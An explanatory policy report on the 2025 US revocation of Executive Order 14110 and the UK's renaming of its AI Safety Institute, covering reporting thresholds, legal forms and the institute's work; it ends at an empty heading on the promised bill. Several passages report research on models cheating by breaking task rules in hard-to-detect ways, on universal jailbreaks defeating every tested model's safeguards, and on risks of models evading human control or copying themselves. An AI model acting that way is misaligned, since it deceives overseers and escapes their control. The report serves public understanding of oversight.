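# How the US and UK reversed or renamed their AI safety commitments in 2025, and whether those commitments had restrained anyone

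## What had the US and UK governments promised on AI safety before 2025?

Between January and June 2025, the US and UK governments, which had led the first international efforts on AI safety, stepped back from or renamed much of what they had set up. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. Both governments declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Each then removed "safety" from the name of its institute for testing AI models.

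The commitments date from October 2023 to August 2024. They mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The worry was that these models might help people make weapons or break into computer systems, or might escape their operators' control.

### The commitments

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed his own administration. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) of the Congressional Research Service counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. Under powers Congress had granted in the Defense Production Act, Biden also directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. This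 requirement gave officials no power to block a release.

Two days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The signatories acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but their commitments were much softer. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they "resolve" to cooperate in identifying and understanding frontier risks and to act on them "as appropriate", with policies that may differ between countries. They also encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The text sets no date except for a further meeting in 2024, and it has no procedure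 for checking compliance or for withdrawing.

On the summit's second day, a smaller group that did not include China discussed testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI recognised the importance of bringing governments and developers together on the subject.

The UK already had a team for this work, the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. In November 2023 ministers turned it into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator", has no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and relies on access that companies had voluntarily pledged to carry out its evaluations. Ministers promised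 to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year to the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. From the start, its scope included both "safety", defined as preventing harms of any kind from AI, deliberate or accidental, and "security", defined as protecting AI systems from attack.

The US AI Safety Institute, created after Biden's order, was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency, and its task was to develop tests and guidelines. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, and planned to work with its British counterpart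 to give the companies feedback on safety. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the agreements, which were memoranda of understanding, as not legally binding.

Britain had already had trouble getting voluntary access to AI systems. Around the Bletchley summit, four large developers had agreed to pre-deployment testing, in which a government body evaluates a system before its public release. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. One press report from the first six months is weak evidence about the whole arrangement, but it shows that a pledge could be in force and still change little.

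South Korea and the UK hosted the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects what the governments agreed. Leaders of ten countries and the EU backed the creation of safety institutes and stated an ambition to link them in an international network. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, this time without China, then wrote that they "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the following summit in France. The UK government's press notice, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as countries agreeing to develop shared thresholds, which was a firmer commitment than the ministers had made.

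Sixteen companies, from Amazon and Google to China's Zhipu.ai, made promises of their own at Seoul. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each undertook to publish a safety framework before the French summit, stating which risks it would find intolerable and how it would keep below them. In the extreme, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could change their approach if they publicly explained why. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who supported the commitments, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models,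 listed twelve companies with published policies, ten of them among the original sixteen.

In its 2024 election manifesto, as quoted by Computer Weekly, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won in July, but the promise had weakened by the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out the new government's legislative programme. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) says the government "will legislate" on employment rights and names a bill, but on AI it says the government "will seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and names no bill. Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) noted that ministers had not proposed any specific law. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* also found no details of an AI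 bill in the briefing notes. It recalls that Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had spoken in February 2024 of a statutory code requiring companies to share test results.

### Legal forms

If the British bill had passed, it would have been the only one of these commitments to become a statute, meaning a law passed by a legislature. A statute binds whoever it names, courts enforce it, and as a rule only another vote of the legislature can repeal it.

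Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) defines an executive order as a directive from the president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. It binds federal agencies much as a law does, but a president can issue one, or cancel a predecessor's, without a vote in Congress. An order that places duties on private companies must rely on the authority of an existing statute, which remains in force after the order is cancelled.

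Ministers or department heads can set up an administrative body without a statute, using powers and money they already have. Such a body can have laboratories and expert staff, but no law fixes its name or tasks, so the people who created it can redirect or close it. A summit declaration has even less legal force. It is a public statement of intent between governments that no parliament ratifies and no court applies, so a government that loses interest can stop acting on it.

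| Instrument | Who promised what, and to whom | Legal form | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | President Biden instructed federal agencies to carry out over 100 actions, including making some developers report to the government | Executive order; the reporting duty drew on the Defense Production Act | Any later president, by signature |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU promised one another to cooperate on frontier AI risks | Summit declaration | Any signatory, for itself |
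| UK AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | The UK government promised Parliament and the public that it would test advanced models and fund safety research | Administrative body without a statute | UK ministers |
| US AI Safety Institute (after October 2023) | The Department of Commerce undertook to develop tests and guidelines for developers and the public | Administrative body without a statute | The Secretary of Commerce |
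| UK testing access (2023) | Leading developers promised the UK government early access to their models | Voluntary pledge | Each developer |
| Seoul government texts (May 2024) | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU, and ministers of 27 and the EU, promised one another joint work on safety science and risk thresholds | Summit declarations | Any signatory, for itself |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies promised the UK and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks and hold back models with unmanageable risks | Voluntary commitments | Each company, for itself |
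| US testing agreements (August 2024) | Anthropic and OpenAI promised the US institute access to new models | Non-binding memoranda | Either party |
| UK frontier AI bill (July 2024) | The Labour government promised voters and Parliament a law on the most powerful models | Manifesto pledge and King's Speech | The government, by not introducing a bill |

### The change of priorities

In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order as a hindrance to innovation, and Donald Trump won the US presidential election on that platform in November. The first of the eight principles in Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), is that AI must be "safe and secure". Trump's replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register,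 2025), makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The emphasis shifted from safety to dominance, but the two policies overlapped. Biden also wanted American leadership in AI, and Trump gave national security as one purpose of dominance.

Britain's government did not change in 2025, and the ministers who renamed the institute belonged to Labour, which had promised binding regulation a few months earlier. But Labour had made economic growth its first mission, and on 13 January 2025 it published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for data centres, computing power and wider use of AI in public services. The technology investor Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan, and the government said it would take forward all 50 of his recommendations. The plan changed what ministers talked about first, but it did not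 reject the earlier work, and Clifford advised the government to keep supporting the safety institute.

Competition with China pushed both governments in the same direction. On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models then on sale, at a reported fraction of the cost. To anyone who already saw AI as a race, this was an argument against rules that might slow American developers. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration but none of the government texts at Seoul, and none of these documents would have bound Chinese developers.

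### The reversals, January to June 2025

- **20 January.** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. He does it in Executive Order 14148, which by his own count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. In the text that the Federal Register (2025) printed, the AI order is item (ggg), between one on vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The opening statement of reasons covers diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and leaves AI out.
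- **23 January.** Trump signs Executive Order 14179. He tells his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order and to write an AI action plan within 180 days.
- **11 February.** The US and the UK decline to sign the Paris declaration, a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.
- **14 February.** The British government renames its institute the AI Security Institute. The initials stay the same. Ten days later ministers explain the change to Parliament in a written statement, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces; they still list risks "from the models themselves" among the reasons for having the institute.
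- **17 March.** Trump formally reports to Congress that Executive Order 14110 has gone, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).
- **3 June.** The US Department of Commerce renames its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

None of these steps needed a vote in Congress or Parliament. Some were rebranding, which changes a name or stated purpose, and some were rollback, which removes a duty, power, budget or activity. A single step can be both. The ease and speed with which the two governments dropped the commitments suggest that they hadn't held anyone back very much.

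The inference conflates three properties, and a commitment can have one without the others. Restraint is the difference between what a government or developer did under a commitment and what it would have done without it. Exit penalty is what a government loses by abandoning a commitment, whether in time, votes, lawsuits, reputation or the cooperation of others. Durability is how likely a commitment is to outlast a change of government or priorities. The next president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but agencies have to carry it out until then. UK AISI had no statutory protection but survived the change of government in July 2024.

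Restraint also has to be measured separately for governments and developers. The commitments restrained a government if they changed how officials used their time, money and powers, for example by leading them to build a testing team or collect reports from companies when they otherwise wouldn't have. They restrained a developer if they led to tests, disclosures, delays or cancelled releases that wouldn't otherwise have happened. OpenAI had adopted its own safety framework the year before the Seoul summit, as its vice-president Anna Makanju pointed out when the company signed, so promising to publish one required little new work. A company with no framework had more to do. A president who revokes an order also frees his agencies from it at once, but doesn't release companies from the promises they made at Seoul. It therefore remains to be shown whether the ease of the reversals means the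 commitments had restrained little, and whether the answer is the same for governments and developers.

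## What did revoking Executive Order 14110 end, and what survived it?

Revoking Executive Order 14110 ended its only requirement for AI developers, which was to report on their largest models to the Department of Commerce. Much of the rest survived in some form. Federal agencies had already finished most of the tasks with deadlines, and the White House budget office replaced its rules on agencies' own use of AI with fairly similar ones. NIST's guidance for developers was voluntary with or without the order.

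### The main provisions

The reporting duty in section 4.2 covered any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and evading human control through deception.

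Each company had to report what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's parameters and how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. Anyone with a very large computing cluster, a group of linked machines that can train a model together, had to report its location and computing power.

The definition of a dual-use model is hard to apply to an unfinished model, and the order had a simpler interim test. It set a compute threshold, above which the duty applied, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The threshold for a model was 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, and it covered machines in a single data centre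 with fast connections between them.

Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report the results of red-team tests but did not require them to run any. Until NIST wrote its guidance on red-teaming, a company had to submit the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a list of dangers, including biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to submit.

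Biden gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidance for developers. NIST had to extend two existing guides, the AI Risk Management Framework and a guide to secure software development, to cover generative AI. It also had to set out procedures for red-teaming and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities.

The rules for the government's own use of AI came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies. Section 10.1 of the order gave OMB 150 days to tell every agency to appoint a chief AI officer and to set minimum safeguards for any AI system that affects people's rights or safety. The suggested safeguards included checks for discrimination, continuous monitoring and human review of adverse decisions. These rules restrained the government itself, because agencies had to meet conditions to use AI in sensitive work.

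Much of the remaining text sets deadlines for studies and guidance. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on AI and cybersecurity in banking, and the Department of Education had a year to produce an AI toolkit for schools. A few provisions went further. Once the Department of Homeland Security had written safety guidelines for power grids and other critical infrastructure, officials had to take steps to make all or part of them compulsory.

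### The revocation and the review

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, the mass revocation of 20 January, according to the Federal Register. Accounts differ on which order did so, probably because the opening of Executive Order 14179, signed three days later, includes the words "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". None of the later order's operative sections revokes anything, and section 5 already refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

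Revoking the order did not by itself cancel what agencies had done under it. Trump dealt with that twice, first in Executive Order 14148, where he told the directors of his domestic and economic policy councils to review all actions taken under the 78 revoked documents, and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. His national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. One of Biden's memoranda, from October 2024, covered AI and served as the US AI Safety Institute's formal charter. Biden had commissioned it in Executive Order 14110, but Trump did not revoke it with the order.

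Section 5 of Executive Order 14179 set out a separate procedure for reviewing actions taken under Biden's AI order. Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto and his national security adviser had to identify any that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI or might obstruct it. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. If this would take time, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

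Under this procedure, an agency's work stayed in place unless the reviewers objected to it and the agency then acted. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, said at the time that completed work would probably remain unless agencies tried to replace it, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Trump did not require the reviewers to publish their findings, so the review's effects are visible mainly in what each agency did afterwards.

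### What happened to each part

Few of the order's tasks with deadlines were left to cancel by the time it was revoked. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on the order's first anniversary, reported that agencies had completed every action due in the first year on schedule. The administration was assessing its own work a week before an election, and some of the actions were modest, such as a request for public comments. But many had results that could outlast the order. Agencies had hired over 250 AI specialists, and a pilot programme had given more than 150 research teams access to computing power and other AI resources. The Department of Commerce had also published its report on models whose parameters anyone can download, which a president could ignore but not undo.

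NIST's guidance was part of this completed work. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), agencies had met the 270-day deadline, and NIST and the US AI Safety Institute later listed published frameworks for generative AI and dual-use models among their results. Neither of Trump's January orders withdrew these frameworks. But the guidance lost its connection to a legal duty, because section 4.2 of Biden's order would have required companies to report their performance in tests based on NIST's procedures. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework, which is older than Biden's order, but left the framework in use.

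OMB had issued two memos under the order, M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI and M-24-18 on their purchases of it. Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise both "as necessary", and on 3 April 2025, ten days late, it replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22. This was a partial rollback that kept much of the structure. Agencies still need a chief AI officer, and for uses that OMB now calls "high-impact" they still have to test a system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it and keep a human responsible for it. OMB dropped the separate steps that M-24-10 had required on equity and algorithmic discrimination. It also moved the deadline for agencies to apply the safeguards or stop using the system from December 2024 to April 2026. That delay may have mattered as much as the new wording.

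One reason for the continuity is that Biden had built on earlier work, some of it Trump's. Section 10.1 of Biden's order gave chief AI officers responsibilities from Executive Order 13960, which Trump had signed in December 2020 to promote trustworthy AI in government. A statute, the Advancing American AI Act, requires agencies to inventory their uses of AI each year, so the inventories could continue without Biden's order.

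Regulations that agencies had finalised under other statutes also stayed in force. The White House's anniversary list includes a Department of Health and Human Services rule that requires health providers to look for and reduce discrimination when they use AI in care, and a rule against bias in automated home valuations. Agencies normally have to go through a new rulemaking to repeal such rules.

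Duties that had not yet begun were more vulnerable. From 2025, recipients of federal research money were due to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. In a May 2025 order on the safety of biological research, Trump told his science office to revise or replace the screening framework behind this requirement. Revoking Executive Order 14110 removed the legal instruction to make the critical infrastructure guidelines compulsory. The anniversary list includes the guidelines but no step to mandate them.

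| Part of the order | Already completed | Ended | Replaced by something similar | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by developers | A compulsory survey in January 2024 | The instruction to collect reports, and work on a quarterly reporting rule | No compulsory replacement | The power to demand information under the Defense Production Act |
| Tasks for NIST | Guidance on generative AI and dual-use models | The link between NIST's red-team guidance and compulsory reports | None needed | The published guidance, all of it voluntary |
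| Agencies' own use of AI | Appointment of chief AI officers and over 250 specialist hires | Separate safeguards on equity and algorithmic discrimination | M-25-21 and M-25-22, in place of M-24-10 and M-24-18 | Yearly inventories of AI uses, which a statute requires |
| Studies, guidance and other rules | Reports and toolkits from the first year | The instruction to make infrastructure guidelines compulsory | DNA screening framework, which Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace | Final regulations based on other statutes |

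### The unfinished reporting rule

Commerce carried out the reporting provision in two stages but finished only the first. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use models. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024).

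Under the proposed rule, a company would have notified BIS every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions about training, security and test results, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop filing.

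BIS justified the reporting requirements mainly by the needs of the defence industry. Their legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets a president gather information about whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that officials had to know how many companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military equipment, and what an enemy might do with them. None of these reasons conflicts with Trump's stated aim of strengthening national security, and the requirements involved little work. BIS estimated 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. Divided among 15 companies, its highest estimate of how many exceeded the thresholds, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

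The public could comment on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024, just over three months before Trump's inauguration. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal that November (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). IAPP reported that both the rulemaking and the submission of safety test results stopped on 20 January 2025. Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule or formally withdrawn it since.

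Revoking Executive Order 14110 ended the instruction to collect reports but not the power to collect them under the Defense Production Act. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 had delegated that power to Commerce, and Executive Order 14148, which revoked 14110, does not list the 2012 order among those it revoked. Trump's officials could therefore have sent out another survey the next day. They had no compulsory scheme to replace the reporting instruction, and when the White House wanted to see unreleased models in 2026, it set up voluntary access through Executive Order 14409.

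If Commerce had finished the reporting rule in time, the rule would have been harder to remove, but officials might still have declined to enforce it. That happened to another Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *B-337935* from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Commerce issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, requiring licences to export advanced AI chips and the parameters of the most advanced models. Companies had to comply from 15 May, but that month the department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. In May 2026 GAO decided that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, a year after officials had stopped applying it. A finished reporting rule might likewise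 have lasted longer than the executive order without having any more effect on developers.

### The compute threshold

When Biden signed the order, no model on the market had been trained with as much computing power as its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, one fifth of the threshold. In September 2024 BIS still wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". On 17 February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3. Epoch estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train it, which would exceed the threshold even if the estimate were four times too high.

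xAI released Grok-3 four weeks after Trump revoked the order. If the duty had applied only to released models, he would have ended it just as it began to matter.

But it also applied to clusters and to planned training, and these crossed the thresholds earlier. By the time of the release xAI had a cluster of about 200,000 chips, many of them Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the calculation is:

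200,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second = 2 × 10^20 operations per second

This is twice the threshold for clusters, which about 100,000 of these chips would have reached. The figure of 10^15 assumes 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 chips would have been enough. The order did not specify a format.

The same numbers give a minimum time for training Grok-3:

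4.6 × 10^26 operations ÷ 2 × 10^20 operations per second = 2.3 million seconds, or about 27 days

No company gets the theoretical maximum out of its chips. Training at 40 per cent of that maximum, which would be a good result for a run of this size, would take about 67 days. xAI released the model 28 days after the revocation, and it also needed time to refine and test the model after the main training run. If Epoch's estimate is roughly right, xAI must have done most of the training while Biden's order was still in force.

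It is less certain whether xAI had to tell the government. The order covered "ongoing or planned activities", but its interim threshold referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which could mean that it applied only after training. The six-month notice period in BIS's proposed rule would have removed the doubt. The survey went out in January 2024, and only the proposed rule required the quarterly updates that would have caught new plans. A company that answered the survey and decided that summer to train a much larger model may therefore have had no enforceable duty to report the change.

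The reporting duty had only partly taken effect when Trump ended it. Commerce had collected information once, in a year when few or no models exceeded the threshold. The regular reporting that would have covered the first wave of larger models never started.

### What companies reported

The White House's anniversary statement says that developers of the most powerful systems had reported to the Commerce Department their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they owned. The department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) has almost the same sentence, so the two statements count as one piece of evidence. Neither names a company or model, or gives the number of reports.

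This silence is partly due to the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials to publish information collected in this way unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The rule protects trade secrets, and companies might have been less frank without it. But it also means nobody outside the government can check what the companies disclosed, or whether everyone who should have reported did so.

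BIS gave one estimate of how many companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters. In September 2024, nearly eight months after sending the survey, it put the number at "between zero and 15", which is not very informative. A lower bound of zero is odd if companies had already reported clusters capable of such training. Either some of those clusters were below the threshold, or BIS preferred a range too wide to reveal anything.

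The reporting requirement was narrower than Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had suggested. In January 2024 she said that companies would have to share information "every time they train a new large language model", as quoted in Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. The threshold was five times the estimate of GPT-4's training compute, so most new language models would not have qualified.

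The filings still count as some restraint on developers, since companies were legally required to give the government information they might otherwise have withheld. It is hard to say how much they would have shared anyway, given that Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntarily agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Neither the White House nor Commerce claimed that a report had led a company to delay a model, change it or run a test it had not planned.

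## What changed when the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute?

After the renaming, the institute's remit no longer covered bias, and it had a new team on crime. Otherwise it did much the same work with more people. It kept testing for dangerous capabilities and for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It had no legal powers over developers under either name, and the government has still not introduced the bill that might have granted them.

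### The announcement

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. Kyle wanted the name to reflect the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, a press release from his Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

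The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Its subjects included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. DSIT also said that the institute would assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It is unclear how much of this was new, since Kyle (2025) described the laboratory as an existing partner in a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee.

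He also told Onwurah that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether closed or open (available for anyone to download). That included open Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1.

The government described the exclusion of bias and freedom of speech both as a change and as how the institute had always worked. In the press release, DSIT said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle repeated this in his letter to the committee. But in a written statement to Parliament on the same day as the letter, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, said that the team's work "doesn't centre on" these subjects and that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". In one sentence of the press release, he also said that the institute's work "won't change" and promised a "renewed focus".

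### The reaction

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". Whether that is true depends on what "security" means. The institute's founding paper used the word only for protecting AI systems, so testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon came under "safety". Kyle and Hogarth used "security" for threats to the country and its citizens. In that sense, much but not all of the institute's early work concerned security. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, listed the four kinds of risk that the newly founded institute would evaluate: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control.

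In early 2024 the institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, to lead its work on societal impacts. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had addressed the risks that AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services, and had invited grant applications on these topics. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Meyer it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms.

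Kyle wrote in his letter that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He did not describe either as testing frontier models, so nobody clearly took over that task. This part of the renaming looks most like a rollback, although Summerfield was still a research director at the institute in June 2026.

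Meyer also wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be concerned with AI "running amok". That was a fair reading of the press release, whose examples all involve people misusing AI. But his article came out just after midnight in London on 14 February, before Kyle spoke in Munich, where he warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. His letter and written statement ten days later both kept loss of control within the institute's work.

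The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more concerned about defence. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was moving towards using frontier models in defence and national security. She welcomed the possibility that the Security Institute would investigate the dangers, such as an enemy extracting sensitive data from a model, but worried that superficial testing would give such systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The press release gave some grounds for that last concern, since it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, although a different government unit had negotiated it.

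### Staff, money and work

The institute has grown on most measures. The AI Safety Institute counted its technical researchers in a February 2024 progress report, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* updated the number that May. The AI Security Institute published its staff numbers and yearly funding on its website in June 2026, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the extra money in that October's Budget.

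| Measure | Under the old name | Under the new name |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 23 in February 2024, more than 30 in May 2024 | More than 100 in June 2026 |
| Funding | £100 million to start the Taskforce, then a promise to continue the 2024–25 level each year | £66 million a year, with another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget |
| Testing before release | Under way by February 2024 | Anthropic's Mythos and Fable by June 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 |
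| Publications | First technical blog post on its evaluations and Inspect, an open-source testing platform, by May 2024 | Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, research on cheating by models in 2026 |
| Research grants | Open to work on societal harms | £5 million Challenge Fund for AI security and safety, with up to £200,000 per project |
| Loss of control | One of four founding risk areas | Covered in the Trends Report and in a letter to the prime minister in November 2026 |

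The renaming did not necessarily cause this growth. In February 2024 the institute was already aiming for 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year, and the later figure for "technical staff" may include people the earlier reports left out. Funding is harder to compare because the Taskforce's £100 million was a starting sum rather than a yearly budget, and the £120 million can't be added to the £66 million unless ministers mean to spend it in a single year. But the figures rule out the idea that Labour changed the name to shrink the institute.

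The Trends Report draws on two years of testing, so it covers work under both names. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models completed under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50 per cent in 2025. The institute's testers also looked for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. They needed minutes to find one in an earlier generation of models and several hours in a later one, but they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. These results don't give the models the clean chit Khlaaf feared, though public results like these can't settle what happens with military systems.

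The report also covered loss of control. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute saw early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments. None of the models spontaneously behaved harmfully.

In 2026 the institute published more worrying research on what it calls cheating, where a model goes outside its task or breaks rules it was given. In September, Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarised the findings as showing that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, particularly in cybersecurity. On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, listed on the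 institute's website). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reported that the directors were "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

The institute's research grants cover a similar mix of subjects. Soon after the renaming, it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund that could pay for at least 25 projects. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported that Hogarth named human oversight of autonomous systems and resistance to misuse among the fund's subjects.

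The institute still depends on developers for access to their models. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it had been one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But by September, the institute said, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to a newer model, Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The newspaper also cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

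British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported this as a resumption of testing. According to The Indian Express, Narayan was confident that access would continue but told reporters that no arrangement was sure to last while Britain depended on foreign technology.

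### The promised bill

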